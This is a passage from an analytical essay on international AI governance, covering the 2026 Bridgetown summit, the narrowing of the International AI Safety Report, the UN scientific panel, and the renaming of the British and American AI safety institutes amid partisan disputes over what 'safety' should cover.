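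Rivalry between the United States and China may explain part of the interest in access. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and presents as a way to narrow the gap between countries. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement on AI opportunities. Both powers want other countries to depend on their technology, so offering access helps them compete. They could lose an advantage by agreeing to limits on their most capable models, so the same rivalry can also keep safety commitments weak.

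Events could also turn governments' attention back to severe risks. At Bridgetown, Guterres pointed to recent cyberattacks and to AI developers' warnings about their own systems. Macron, whose 2025 summit had largely ignored severe risks, told the meeting by video that accepting a set of AI security principles should be a condition of entering markets. Access to AI was still on the agenda, but he evidently now thought these risks were more urgent.

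The wider agenda may still have done harm. A two-day summit has time for a limited number of sessions, and access gave hosts a respectable topic to discuss instead of limits on frontier models. Comparing six meetings with different hosts and formats can't separate these causes. Drafts of the Paris statement would be better evidence, because they could show whether anyone had proposed thresholds, who objected, and whether the objection was related to access.

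### A narrower report and a broader panel

While the summits' scope widened, the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, became narrower. Its 2025 edition had a section on the global divide in AI research and development. Few countries could afford the computing power or attract the experts needed to develop leading models. The report treated this divide as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from AI's effects on society rather than from a faulty or misused model.

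The 2026 edition no longer treats this divide as a separate risk. Only effects on jobs and on human autonomy still have their own sections as systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues report how unevenly people use AI, but as a fact about adoption rather than a risk. As a result, the edition prepared for the summit most concerned with access covers who can build AI in less depth than any other edition.

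The UN's scientific panel has taken over much of the subject. According to Tanner and colleagues, its first report describes the divide as a lack of capacity to influence AI's development as well as a lack of access. The day before the Bridgetown summit, the panel released a brief on capacity, explaining that countries can find out where AI is unsafe by testing it in their own languages.

A drawback of this division of labour is that a minister who reads only the safety report may not consider that dependence on a foreign developer could be dangerous. Even after reading both reports, a minister will still have to decide how to divide the money. The panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence.

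The panel's breadth also brought safety to a wider audience, which supporters of a narrow remit might not expect. Several participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the panel's report had taken the UN beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Many of the delegations in Geneva were new to the subject, and some probably came because of the AI divide. They heard the panel, co-chaired by Bengio, say that control methods were lagging behind what AI agents could do.

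### From "safety" to "security"

Britain changed the remit of its AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

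The institute's scope had never been as broad as that of its American counterpart. Alondra Nelson had complained to Semafor in 2024 that Britain was trying to restrict safety to technical problems with future advanced AI. But the institute had studied harms to society as well as dangerous capabilities.

The institute kept working on alignment after its name changed. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, an international research fund that began with £15 million. It also continued to study some social effects, such as how persuasive chatbots are and whether people become emotionally dependent on them. Its work on "security" therefore covered more than attacks by criminals and hostile states, but bias was the clearest omission.

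Britain has other bodies that deal with discrimination, including its equality and data-protection regulators. But the institute can test some models before release because it has voluntary agreements with their developers. If no regulator has similar access, officials may find bias only after companies have started using a model.

The American institute started with a broader mandate. Semafor reported that it ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills when the Biden administration created the institute. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer included the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead prioritized reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to test for national-security risks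 and work closely with industry.

### Did the broad label make safety a target?

Some people had predicted trouble for a broad definition of safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Semafor in 2024 that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' loans fair were different problems and so needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also advised people to name the particular danger they meant, such as deepfakes.

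Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes an earlier dispute over companies' attempts to stop image generators from showing only white professionals. When the correction went too far, a generator could portray America's founding fathers as Black. Many conservatives took such pictures as proof that AI companies were "woke", and Elon Musk led an effort to redefine safety as removing such limits.

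That summer the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he ended its provisions on dangerous models along with those on bias. The repeal is the best evidence that combining the two concerns did political harm, because the complaint about "Radical Leftwing Ideas" fits rules about bias much better than tests for biological weapons.

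The other reason would have applied to a narrow order too. Having to test a model for dangerous capabilities may delay its release, whether or not anyone also tests it for bias. People who never mention discrimination can still face opposition when they ask for restrictions. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that would suit it. He was attacking its warnings about powerful AI, not its work on fairness.

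Nelson also disputed that a broad agenda is necessarily partisan. She named young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers as concerns with some support in both American parties. In 2026 G7 leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online that included safeguards for chatbots. A campaign about extinction might gain supporters by adding these harms but lose some by adding the ethnic mix of generated pictures, so the choice of harms probably matters more than their number.

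It is also unclear whether narrowing its scope protected the American institute. It survived, and in May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But it had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under its old name in 2024, so companies had been willing to work with the broader institute too.

CAISI's position is still weak. In an executive order of June 2026, Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, while CAISI's parent agency has only a consultative role. The order doesn't specify what tests officials should run in those 30 days, or whether CAISI should run them.

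Britain's institute fared better, but it also had support from both main parties, which a new name alone can't create. A Conservative government founded it and a Labour government kept it, so neither party had much reason to treat it as the other's project.

Describing the work as security has another drawback, because governments usually protect their own citizens first. The American order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 treated them as a possible threat. Preventing catastrophe doesn't require that attitude, since a pandemic would spread across borders. But an institute that survives because its work counts as national security may struggle to work on safeguards in Telugu or incident teams in poor countries, even when that would prevent serious harm.
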